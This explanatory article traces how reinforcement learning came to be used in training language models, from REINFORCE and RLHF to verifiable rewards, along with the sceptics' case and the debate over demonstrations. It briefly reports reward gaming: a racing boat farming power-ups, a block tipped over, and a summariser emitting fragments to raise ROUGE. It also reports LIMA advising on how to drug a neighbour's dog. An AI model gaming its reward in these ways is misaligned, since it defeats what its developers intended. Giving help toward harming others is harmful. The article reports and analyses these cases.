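# From human feedback to reasoning models: how reinforcement learning became central to training language models

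## How a language model learns from examples, ratings and checked answers

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program acts, something scores the result, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. For years, large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learned almost entirely by imitating text that people had written. Many researchers thought reinforcement learning was too wasteful and unstable to matter for these models. That opinion changed in two stages. By 2022 developers were using human ratings of a model's answers as the score, which produced the first widely used assistants. From 2024 they also used programs that check whether an answer is correct, which produced "reasoning models" that write out long working before they answer. Researchers still disagree about how much the later method owes to the earlier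 one, and how much either adds to what a model has already learned from text.

The disagreement depends on what each kind of training does to a model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. A developer can teach a model to solve this problem by writing out a solution for it to copy, by asking a person which of two attempts is better, or by running a program that checks whether the model's answer is 77.

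### Pretraining, and why a base model may not answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" is likely to follow "so long and thanks for" and "wasn't" is not. To generate text, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats with the longer text.

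The probabilities come from pretraining. Engineers run the network over a body of text, now trillions of tokens long, and at each position they adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that came next more probable. Predicting the next token is the whole task, but doing it well requires many kinds of knowledge. The token after "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic, and the token after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" depends on literary history.

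The result is a base model, which continues text. It sometimes continues a question with the answer, because its training text contains many lists of questions with answers under them. But the training text also contains exam papers, where one question follows another. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Ivison (2025), in the lecture *"Modern" RL for LMs*, shows a base model that continued "What is 2+2?" with more sums. When Ivison put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model produced "Four", then added a remark about differentiation and some Chinese text about the speed of light.

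Similarly, a base model may well continue the primes question with the correct answer, 77, but it may also continue with another question, about the primes below 30. So the difficulty is at least partly unreliability, not only missing knowledge.

### Copying a written answer

The obvious remedy is to show the model what an answer looks like. Somebody writes a demonstration: "The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their sum is 77." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further next-token training on many such pairs of prompt and response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^*$ for the demonstration, $y^*_t$ for its token number $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The objective is to maximise the log-probability of the given answer:

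$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is a sum over all $T$ tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the part of the demonstration before it ($y^*_{<t}$), so the model learns from every token. After "Their sum is", training makes "77" more likely, whatever the model would have produced itself. Training also favours "Their sum is" over "Adding these gives", although this difference in wording doesn't matter. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this procedure behaviour cloning.

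A demonstration contains a lot of information but is expensive to produce. The writer must be able to do the task, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the work as slow and costly. For one multilingual collection, Aya, some 3,000 volunteers wrote about 204,000 examples. Developers can also convert older datasets with templates or have another language model write the examples. Both methods are cheaper, but the quality of the result then depends on the quality of its source.

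### Scoring the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer $y$ without being given $y^*$, and receives a reward $R(x,y)$, a number that measures how good the answer is. *Policy Gradients and Variance Reduction*, a set of Oakland University course slides, explains that supervised learning provides a correct label for each input, while reinforcement learning provides only a score. The model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Each action is a token, and the situation in which the model acts is the text so far.

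The objective is to maximise the expected reward of the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts drawn from $D$ and answers drawn from the model. To raise $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. For a single prompt, $J$ is the sum over all possible answers of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The reward of a fixed answer does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probability changes, and by the chain rule $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives the basic policy gradient:

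$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the sampled answer $y$ more likely. The factor $R(x,y)$ sets how far to go in that direction. The whole expression is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling some of them. This algorithm is called REINFORCE, and Lambert derives the more elaborate methods now in use from it. The formula does not differentiate the reward, so the reward can be a person's opinion or the output of a program, and nobody has to know how to write a better answer.

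Reinforcement learning on checked answers closely resembles SFT. Suppose the whole output is a number, the model produces 77 with probability $p$, and 77 earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The expected reward is then $p$, and its gradient is $p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$. Fine-tuning on the demonstration "77" has the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p$. Both gradients point the same way, but the first is smaller by the factor $p$. This hardly matters if the model is right half the time, but a model that is right once in a million attempts needs a million attempts, on average, to produce each success that training can reinforce. This is why the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts (pass@k) comes up repeatedly in debates about the method.

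With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula as it stands only makes correct answers more likely. Trainers therefore almost always subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each reward. If two of eight sampled answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, and training makes the wrong ones less likely. Group-based policy optimisation uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. As Lambert shows, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer does not change the expected gradient. It also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

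### A comparison and a check

The reward can be based on a rater's preferences between answers. Suppose the model has produced two answers to the primes question. One lists the eight primes and gives 77, and the other gives only "77". A rater prefers the one with the list. This judgement is recorded as a single bit, which shows which answer the rater preferred but not that 77 is correct. If one answer had counted 1 as a prime and reached 78, and the other had left out 2 and reached 75, the rater could still have picked one of them. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

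Human comparisons are poor evidence of whether a sum is correct, but they may be the only evidence available for a poem or an explanation of opportunity cost, and people can judge many things they could not write themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons, and uses its scores as the reward. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its earlier probabilities. Although judging is easier than writing, comparison data is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract at about half a million dollars, with delivery over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable.

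Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. For mathematics, the model learns to put its final answer in an agreed format, usually a box. The program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one, 77. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. For code, the program runs tests. These checks measure correctness but not clarity, and a response that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel still earns 1.

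Once the answer key exists, checking each answer takes almost no computing. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, reports in *Lecture 5* that generating its answers took 5 to 14 times as much computing as the training updates did.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a demonstration supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a scored attempt supplies about one bit. When answers are thousands of tokens long, a scored attempt therefore supplies roughly a thousand times less information per token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million scored attempts, which by this estimate supplied 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. The actual amount is lower, because a predictable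 score carries less than one bit. If a model is right 99 times in 100, each score carries about 0.08 bits on average.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same disparity and calls the method's success puzzling. The arithmetic seems right, but it counts all bits equally, whether or not they are relevant to the developer's goal. Many of the bits in a demonstration only specify wording, while the checker's one bit records whether the answer is correct, which is what the developer wants.

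### Which step earned the score, and whose mistakes to learn from

Suppose a sampled answer lists all eight primes and adds them correctly as far as 58, but then gives 58 + 19 as 76. The reward is 0. Only the last step was wrong, but the basic policy gradient applies the same score to every token. With a baseline, that score is negative, so training makes the correct list less likely along with the wrong sum. Working out which steps earned the final score is called the credit assignment problem. Simple methods rely on averaging over many attempts. Correct lists appear more often in answers that end in 77, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, adds a network that estimates a separate value at each token. This assigns credit more precisely but requires training another large model.

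The same wrong answer illustrates on-policy learning, which means learning from outputs that the current model itself produced. The author of the demonstration did not write "58 + 19 = 76", so supervised fine-tuning on it contains nothing about that slip or about recovering from it. Sampling from the model brings up the slips it really makes. Ivison counts this among the main reasons for using reinforcement learning at all, along with the prospect of going beyond whoever wrote the examples. It has a practical cost. The average in the policy gradient is over answers from the present model, and after each update the old answers come from a slightly different one, so that trainers must either generate new ones or reweight the old. (For comparison data people use the term more loosely, of answers from the same family of models.)

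### Working before the answer

Nothing described so far requires the model to show its working. The intermediate text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. For the primes question, it might go through the numbers from 2, rule out 4 because it is 2 × 2, collect the eight primes, and add them one at a time, with running totals of 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77. Writing out the steps helps because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so at the last step it only has to add 19 to the 58 it has already written.

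A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. For hard problems, the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. Demonstrations can teach this if someone writes out the reasoning. Training on checked answers doesn't require anyone to do so, because a program checks only the final answer, and training reinforces whatever reasoning tended to come before correct answers. But a single score then covers thousands of tokens, which makes credit assignment, or working out which tokens contributed to the result, harder.

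### Positions and dates

Sceptics of reinforcement learning held that it was impractical for language models, because a single noisy score gives a model too little to learn from when outputs are long and there are so many possible ones. Researchers disagreed about demonstrations. Some thought good ones were enough to make a capable assistant, while others thought copying them left faults that only feedback on the model's own outputs could remove. Supporters of human feedback argued that ratings provide a usable reward where no answer key exists. Advocates of verifiable rewards reply that when an answer can be checked, the check is a better reward than an opinion. The most radical position is that learning should start from acting and seeing what follows, rather than from what people have written or rated.

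- 2015: Researchers at Facebook apply REINFORCE to networks that generate text.
- 2016: Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compares intelligence to a cake on which reinforcement learning is the cherry.
- 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind train agents on human comparisons of short clips of behaviour.
- 2019: OpenAI applies reinforcement learning from human preferences to a language model.
- 2022: OpenAI publishes InstructGPT and, in November, releases ChatGPT.
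- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, a reasoning model.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases the reasoning model R1 with open weights.
- April 2026: DeepSeek releases a preview of V4, a pair of open models with two reasoning modes.

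## The case that reinforcement learning was impractical

At the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports LeCun's premise that the number of samples a large network needs depends on how much information it has to predict. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, and a label chosen from a thousand categories carries at most about ten. By LeCun's count, a network that predicts the missing part of an image or a video gets millions of bits from each sample. If this is right, a large network could not learn most of what it needs from rewards, because there would never be enough of them.

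In 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" learning, in which a program hides part of the input and the network predicts it from the rest, so the labels come from the data itself. Pretraining on next tokens is self-supervised, so the revised cake fairly describes how developers later built language models, with a great deal of pretraining, some fine-tuning on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning last.

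Reinforcement learning researchers responded with their own version of the cake. DeepMind's version, which Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed at the same conference in 2017, had countless cherries on top. Abbeel's example was Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats the result of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, so that the attempt still earns a reward. This works well for a robot arm, because an arm that misses one point has reached another. It is less clear how the method would apply to translation, since a bad translation may not achieve any other useful goal.

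LeCun's objections have since changed. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he describes human-feedback training as related to, but simpler than, the credit assignment used in games, and he notes that a computer can run programs and check proofs. He now objects to the expense of supervised fine-tuning, because experts cannot write answers to an endless range of questions. He calls producing many token sequences and rating them a "very primitive" form of search, and thinks that search should work on abstract representations instead of words.

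### Samples, rewards and luck

The cake analogy was an argument from principle, whereas Irpan (2018) collected evidence from practice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. "Deep" means that the policy is a neural network. Irpan was a critic from inside the field who worked on robotics at Google Brain and believed that the method could eventually succeed.

Atari video games were the standard test. Rainbow DQN, then one of the most efficient methods, needed about 18 million frames of each game before its median score across 57 games matched human performance. That is about 83 hours of play, for games that most people pick up within a few minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, and the 2015 DQN system had not reached the same level after 200 million. A DeepMind project that taught simulated bodies to run over obstacles took 6,400 processor-hours, by Irpan's reading.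 A 2012 system produced comparable movement without training, by planning each action inside the physics simulator. Irpan admits that the comparison is unfair, because the planner could use the simulator's physics and the trained policy could not, but the result still matters to anyone who just wants the robot to move.

Irpan also grants that needing many samples hardly matters where experience is easy to generate, as it is in games. Designing the reward is a separate difficulty, because the designer has to specify exactly what is wanted in a form that a policy can learn from. In one boat-racing game, the reward included points for collecting power-ups, and the trained boat collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. In a block-stacking task, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy learned to tip the block over. Rewarding only the finished stack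 would have closed this loophole, but a policy that never stacks a block by accident would never receive that reward.

In one of Irpan's cases, researchers at Salesforce trained a text summariser to raise its ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written summary. Salesforce chose another model over the one with the highest score, which produced fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race."

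Results also depended on luck. Irpan trained a policy ten times on one of the simplest control tasks, balancing a pendulum, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Seven runs worked and three failed, which counted as a working method by the field's standards. Irpan quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, that supervised learning "wants to work" while reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". When supervised learning fails three times in ten, a researcher can be fairly sure there is a bug. In reinforcement learning, the cause could also be a badly chosen setting or the seed, and the only way to find out is to run more experiments.

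In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that preceded PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Only the random seeds differed between runs. When the researchers averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test would have supported that conclusion (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one division shows that a researcher could have published such a result, but not how often chance would produce it. According to *How Many Random Seeds* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's group reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did the group's own.

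*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only a small amount of play. With five runs per task, comparing average scores made a worthless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Several well-known advances on the benchmark vanished or reversed once the analysts accounted for the uncertainty.

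Results depended on the implementation and the network size as well as the random seed. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, all with the same small network, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, changing the network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 lowered the average score from 2,201 to −1,180. So when a paper reported a better algorithm, the improvement might have come from better code or from a network that happened to suit the settings.

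These difficulties don't prove that reinforcement learning is unsound. *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, a letter in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, calls the algorithms finicky and estimates that someone skilled at tuning might get 10 or 100 times better performance. It adds that supervised deep learning was just as finicky a decade earlier and became robust through research. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still warns that a good result from a single lucky random seed is not evidence.

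### Whole-sequence scores for text

Text looked especially hard for reinforcement learning, because the number of possible actions at each step is the size of the vocabulary. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) nevertheless gave two good reasons to try it. First, a model trained to copy correct text gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, a problem they called exposure bias. Second, training scored one word at a time, while researchers judged the finished text by measures such as ROUGE or BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. REINFORCE can train a model on BLEU even though BLEU is not differentiable.

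The Facebook team never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random policy, and they attributed this to the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained model chooses among all 10,000 at every position, which makes 10⁴⁰ possibilities for a ten-word headline. A model already trained to predict the next word chooses, in effect, among about 50. That leaves roughly 10¹⁷ possibilities, which is still enormous, but many of them share phrases with the reference and so earn some BLEU.

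Their method, MIXER, therefore began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, with the whole sentence's score as the reward, and kept next-word training for the rest. The portion trained with REINFORCE gradually grew backwards until it covered the whole sentence. The team compared MIXER with next-word training alone and with Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which sometimes feeds the model its own words during training but uses no reward.

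| Task (measure) | Next-word training | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER won on all three tasks. In translation, though, DAD achieved about four fifths of the gain without any reward, so most of the improvement may have come from practice on the model's own words. Summarisation is better evidence that the reward helped, since DAD made the model slightly worse there. The summaries also illustrate Irpan's point about measures. When Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER to raise ROUGE, its headlines scored 5.80 on BLEU, which is also supposed to measure their quality. The model that had only learned to predict words scored 8.16.

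Machine translation became the main testing ground, with mixed results. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called the training unstable and difficult with large models and datasets. But they compared the available techniques systematically and reached the best result to date on a standard Chinese-to-English test, a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning was impractical. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, found that the gains came from isolated experiments and were hard to repeat over stronger systems. One team had raised its BLEU score with reinforcement learning, but human judges saw no improvement.

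Choshen, Fox and colleagues made the strongest criticism in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Reinforcement learning raised their German-to-English system's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score was 30.72. A constant reward carries no information about translation quality, so the improvement was very unlikely to be due to the reward.

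A constant reward can change a model because training takes only a few samples in each context. On average the updates cancel, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9. Nine times in ten it draws that token, and the update raises the token's score by an amount proportional to 0.1. One time in ten it draws a different token, and the favoured token's score falls by an amount proportional to 0.9. The rises and falls balance over many draws, but a few draws will usually produce only the small rises. Likely tokens then become likelier whether or not they are good choices. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, and suspected that a more peaked distribution was enough to raise BLEU.

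They also tested how far a useful reward could move a model. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the right token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that the model initially preferred earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 updates, REINFORCE had made the right token the most probable only where it had started second. Where it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In the real translation system, the right token was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. On this evidence, reinforcement learning could correct a model that was already nearly right, and Choshen and colleagues noted that reranking the model's top candidates might do that more easily.

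Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that Choshen's team had left the model little to learn by applying the reward to the same collection of text it was pretrained on. They also found small gains in that setup, of about half a BLEU point at most. They then took a model pretrained on one collection and rewarded it for translating another, a set of subtitles from TED talks. Policy-gradient training raised its score from 20.35 to 24.86 BLEU, and a related method that compares five samples for each sentence raised it to 27.08. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference translations reached 29.38, so the better of the two reward-based methods achieved about three quarters of that improvement using scores alone.

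A constant reward left the model at 20.35. It made the distribution more peaked than any of the useful rewards did, yet the translations got no better, which is hard to reconcile with peakiness as the general explanation. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline added almost two points over the plain method. The reply thus shows that a reward can teach a translation model something when there is something left to learn, but not that the original small gains were due to the reward. It also concedes the major point that all of these methods would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never produce a translation that earned any reward.

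### Success in games, failure on the web

The sceptics had to explain some of reinforcement learning's famous successes. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 its successor AlphaZero learned without human games and played even better. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat top professionals at the team video game Dota 2, after training with PPO in practice matches against earlier versions of itself.

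Irpan's explanation predates the Dota victory but also applies to it. Reinforcement learning tends to work where a program can generate almost unlimited experience, the policy can play against itself, and the reward is either impossible to game or arrives quickly and often. Simplifying the problem also helps. OpenAI's early Dota program, for example, played only one character, one against one, in the opening phase of the game. Two-player games offer nearly all of these advantages. Translation offered few of them. Experience was easy to generate, but the reward was a crude proxy that arrived at the end of the sentence.

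The successes also depended on infrastructure that few people had. In an interview with Lambert, former DeepMind researcher Finbarr Timbers says that internal Google tools made it easy to launch the many cooperating processes such training requires, and that doing the same outside the company was painful. Lambert puts the open-source equivalents about six years behind.

With its Universe project, OpenAI tried to get beyond single games by training general agents on a large collection of video games and web tasks. The project failed. Karpathy, who worked within it on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, told Patel years later in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent pressing keys at random almost never completes a web task, so it uses a huge amount of computing and learns nothing. He thinks the language model had to come first, and he now regards the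 whole period of training on games, including OpenAI's early work, as "a misstep".

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who created PPO, judges the project less harshly. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of another interview, quotes him as calling Universe "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early". Both men were speaking with hindsight, which makes it easier to identify what was missing. But they agree that the tasks were reasonable and that an untrained network had no way to begin on them.

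In Lambert's timeline, reinforcement learning slowed down and lost much of its standing after the big game projects ended. Joseph Suarez, who develops software for reinforcement learning, blames the field's own habits. *Reinforcement Learning Is Hitting Its Inflection Point* (2025) credits his post "The Tragedy of Reinforcement Learning" with setting out both the difficulties and a way forward. He makes a similar case on the blog of his company, Puffer, arguing that the common benchmarks were slow and academic budgets were small, so researchers could not afford enough experiments. They published algorithms that did 20 per cent better than a rival, even though the choice of settings alone could make a threefold difference. He says academia treated many of the people who built faster simulators so badly that they left. Suarez also found that rewriting simulators in C made training a hundred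 times faster, which suggests that a good part of the notorious expense came from bad engineering.

This is one participant's view, and Suarez sells support for fast reinforcement learning tools, but some evidence supports it. Puffer's software trains a small network on its own version of the Atari game Breakout at up to 4 million steps a second on one graphics card. At that speed, it would take less than five seconds to run as many steps as Irpan's 18 million frames. *On RL Stagnation*, by another researcher, agrees that the field should have cared more about how long training takes than about how many samples it uses. But it doubts that overfitting to benchmarks was the main problem, and points out that poor experimental rigour is just as common in other fields. It sees reinforcement learning as different because a researcher often has to design the environment as well as the algorithm.

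### Cost, reward and the untrained start

The sceptics' case contains three independent objections, and engineering could reduce only one of them, the cost. Instability adds to that cost, because the remedy for an unlucky random seed is to pay for more runs. Faster simulators helped with games, but they do little for a language model, which has to run a very large network for every token it produces. Developers later dealt with the cost mainly by spending more, once they had results that seemed to justify it.

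More computing power would not have solved the reward problem, because models would only have learned to exploit the flaws in ROUGE sooner. Text generation lacked a score worth optimizing, and many researchers assumed that human evaluation would be too expensive to provide one. Irpan did list rewards learned from human ratings as a possible solution, and cited a 2017 experiment in which such a reward had been easier to learn from than the hand-written one. Programs that check answers would later avoid much of the difficulty for mathematics and code, but not for poems or advice.

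The objection to starting from an untrained network was the strongest of the three. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* argued that "pure" reinforcement learning, without prior knowledge or instruction, was fundamentally flawed. AlphaZero is hard to reconcile with so general a claim, because it started untrained and learned by playing itself. But an untrained player that faces a copy of itself in a game without draws wins about half the time, so it has successes to learn from at the start, while an untrained translator has none. The people who made reinforcement learning work for text agreed with the critics on this point. MIXER had already used supervised learning before reinforcement learning in 2015, and the first AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from its own. Irpan listed the same recipe among his hopes for the field, with reinforcement learning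 as "the fine-tuning step" after supervised learning. The developers of later language models also accepted the objection and began with a pretrained model.

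## Are demonstrations enough? The arguments on both sides

Starting from a pretrained model helped reinforcement learning because the model already produced some outputs worth rewarding. But if a base model already contains most of what an assistant needs, a set of good demonstrations might be enough to bring it out, without reinforcement learning. By 2023 developers had tried this on a large scale, calling it instruction tuning. They collected many tasks, phrased each as an instruction followed by its answer, and fine-tuned a base model on the collection, which could contain millions of examples.

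### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a thousand examples could be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, with no reward and no human ratings. Of the pairs, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They wanted prompts that differed widely and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

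Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same base model on 52 times as many demonstrations.

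Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. Some of their smaller experiments fit this well. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve it, while filtering out poor answers raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was first trained without any example conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when the team tested it in dialogue. After they added 30 example dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so they probably brought out an ability it already had.

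The comparison with DaVinci003 can't show what human feedback contributed to either model, because the two had different base models as well as different tuning. The team also didn't try reinforcement learning on LIMA itself. The comparison with Alpaca does hold the base model fixed, and it supports the narrower conclusion that a small, careful set of demonstrations can beat a large, less careful one. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that such examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product. LIMA also recommended an antihistamine when one prompt described a plan to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

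### Style without the facts

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), released the same month, examined a cheaper source of demonstrations, ChatGPT's own answers. Many open-source developers were fine-tuning their models on these answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. The Berkeley team fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the resulting answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

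The team then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix had impressed the raters, but it made the models less accurate than before. The models had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily tuned model 81 per cent. A second answer from ChatGPT did so 83 per cent of the time. In one example, the team asked the imitation model how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, which they do by adding a network that estimates values, as PPO does. The model's answer had a confident introduction,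 a tidy list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout.

This result casts some doubt on LIMA's ratings, since they also came from crowd workers, who may miss errors in a well-presented answer. But it does not contradict the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, because Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns to extract it through fine-tuning. They differed from LIMA on how much of an achievement the right style was. The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with either account, because narrow demonstrations did raise accuracy. They may have taught the models new facts, or only the short form of answer that the test expects.

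As a remedy, Gudibande and colleagues proposed a better base model rather than reinforcement learning. Neither study compared demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same model, so the case for training with a reward has to rest on other arguments.

### Errors that compound

One argument that demonstrations are not enough is based on exposure bias, a problem robotics researchers had studied before large language models existed. If a car learns to steer by copying a human driver, its examples come only from the middle of the road, because the human stays there. If the car drifts towards the verge, it has no examples of how to get back.

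Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step can cost at most 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ in a situation that the expert would have reached. The total cost $C$ then satisfies

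$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake. The other appears because that mistake can put the learner in an unfamiliar situation, where it may go wrong at every remaining step.

A learner with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and about a one in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. If one slip spoils every step after it, an average of about 37 steps in a 100-step task will be wrong. (The match with the 37 per cent above is a coincidence.) If the learner recovers immediately from every slip, an average of only one step will be wrong.

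Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, has the learner act while the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then trains on these corrections together with all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. Leaving aside a constant, this gives a policy with

$$C(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the learner brings about, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$, but if mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, published in 2020, proves that without further assumptions no method can improve on the quadratic growth, even if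 the learner can consult the expert at any time.

DAgger never uses a reward. The expert still supplies the correct action, and the only change is that the learner's actions determine which situations arise. So the argument supports training on the model's own outputs, which could mean asking skilled writers to continue a model's flawed drafts.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to text. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model openings to continue, some taken from Wikipedia and some written by the model itself. If errors compounded, continuations of real text should have been much better, and increasingly so for longer openings. But the BLEU score for continuations of real text, divided by the score for continuations of the model's own text, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words.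 Even when the researchers scrambled the word order of the opening, the model soon went back to writing reasonable sentences.

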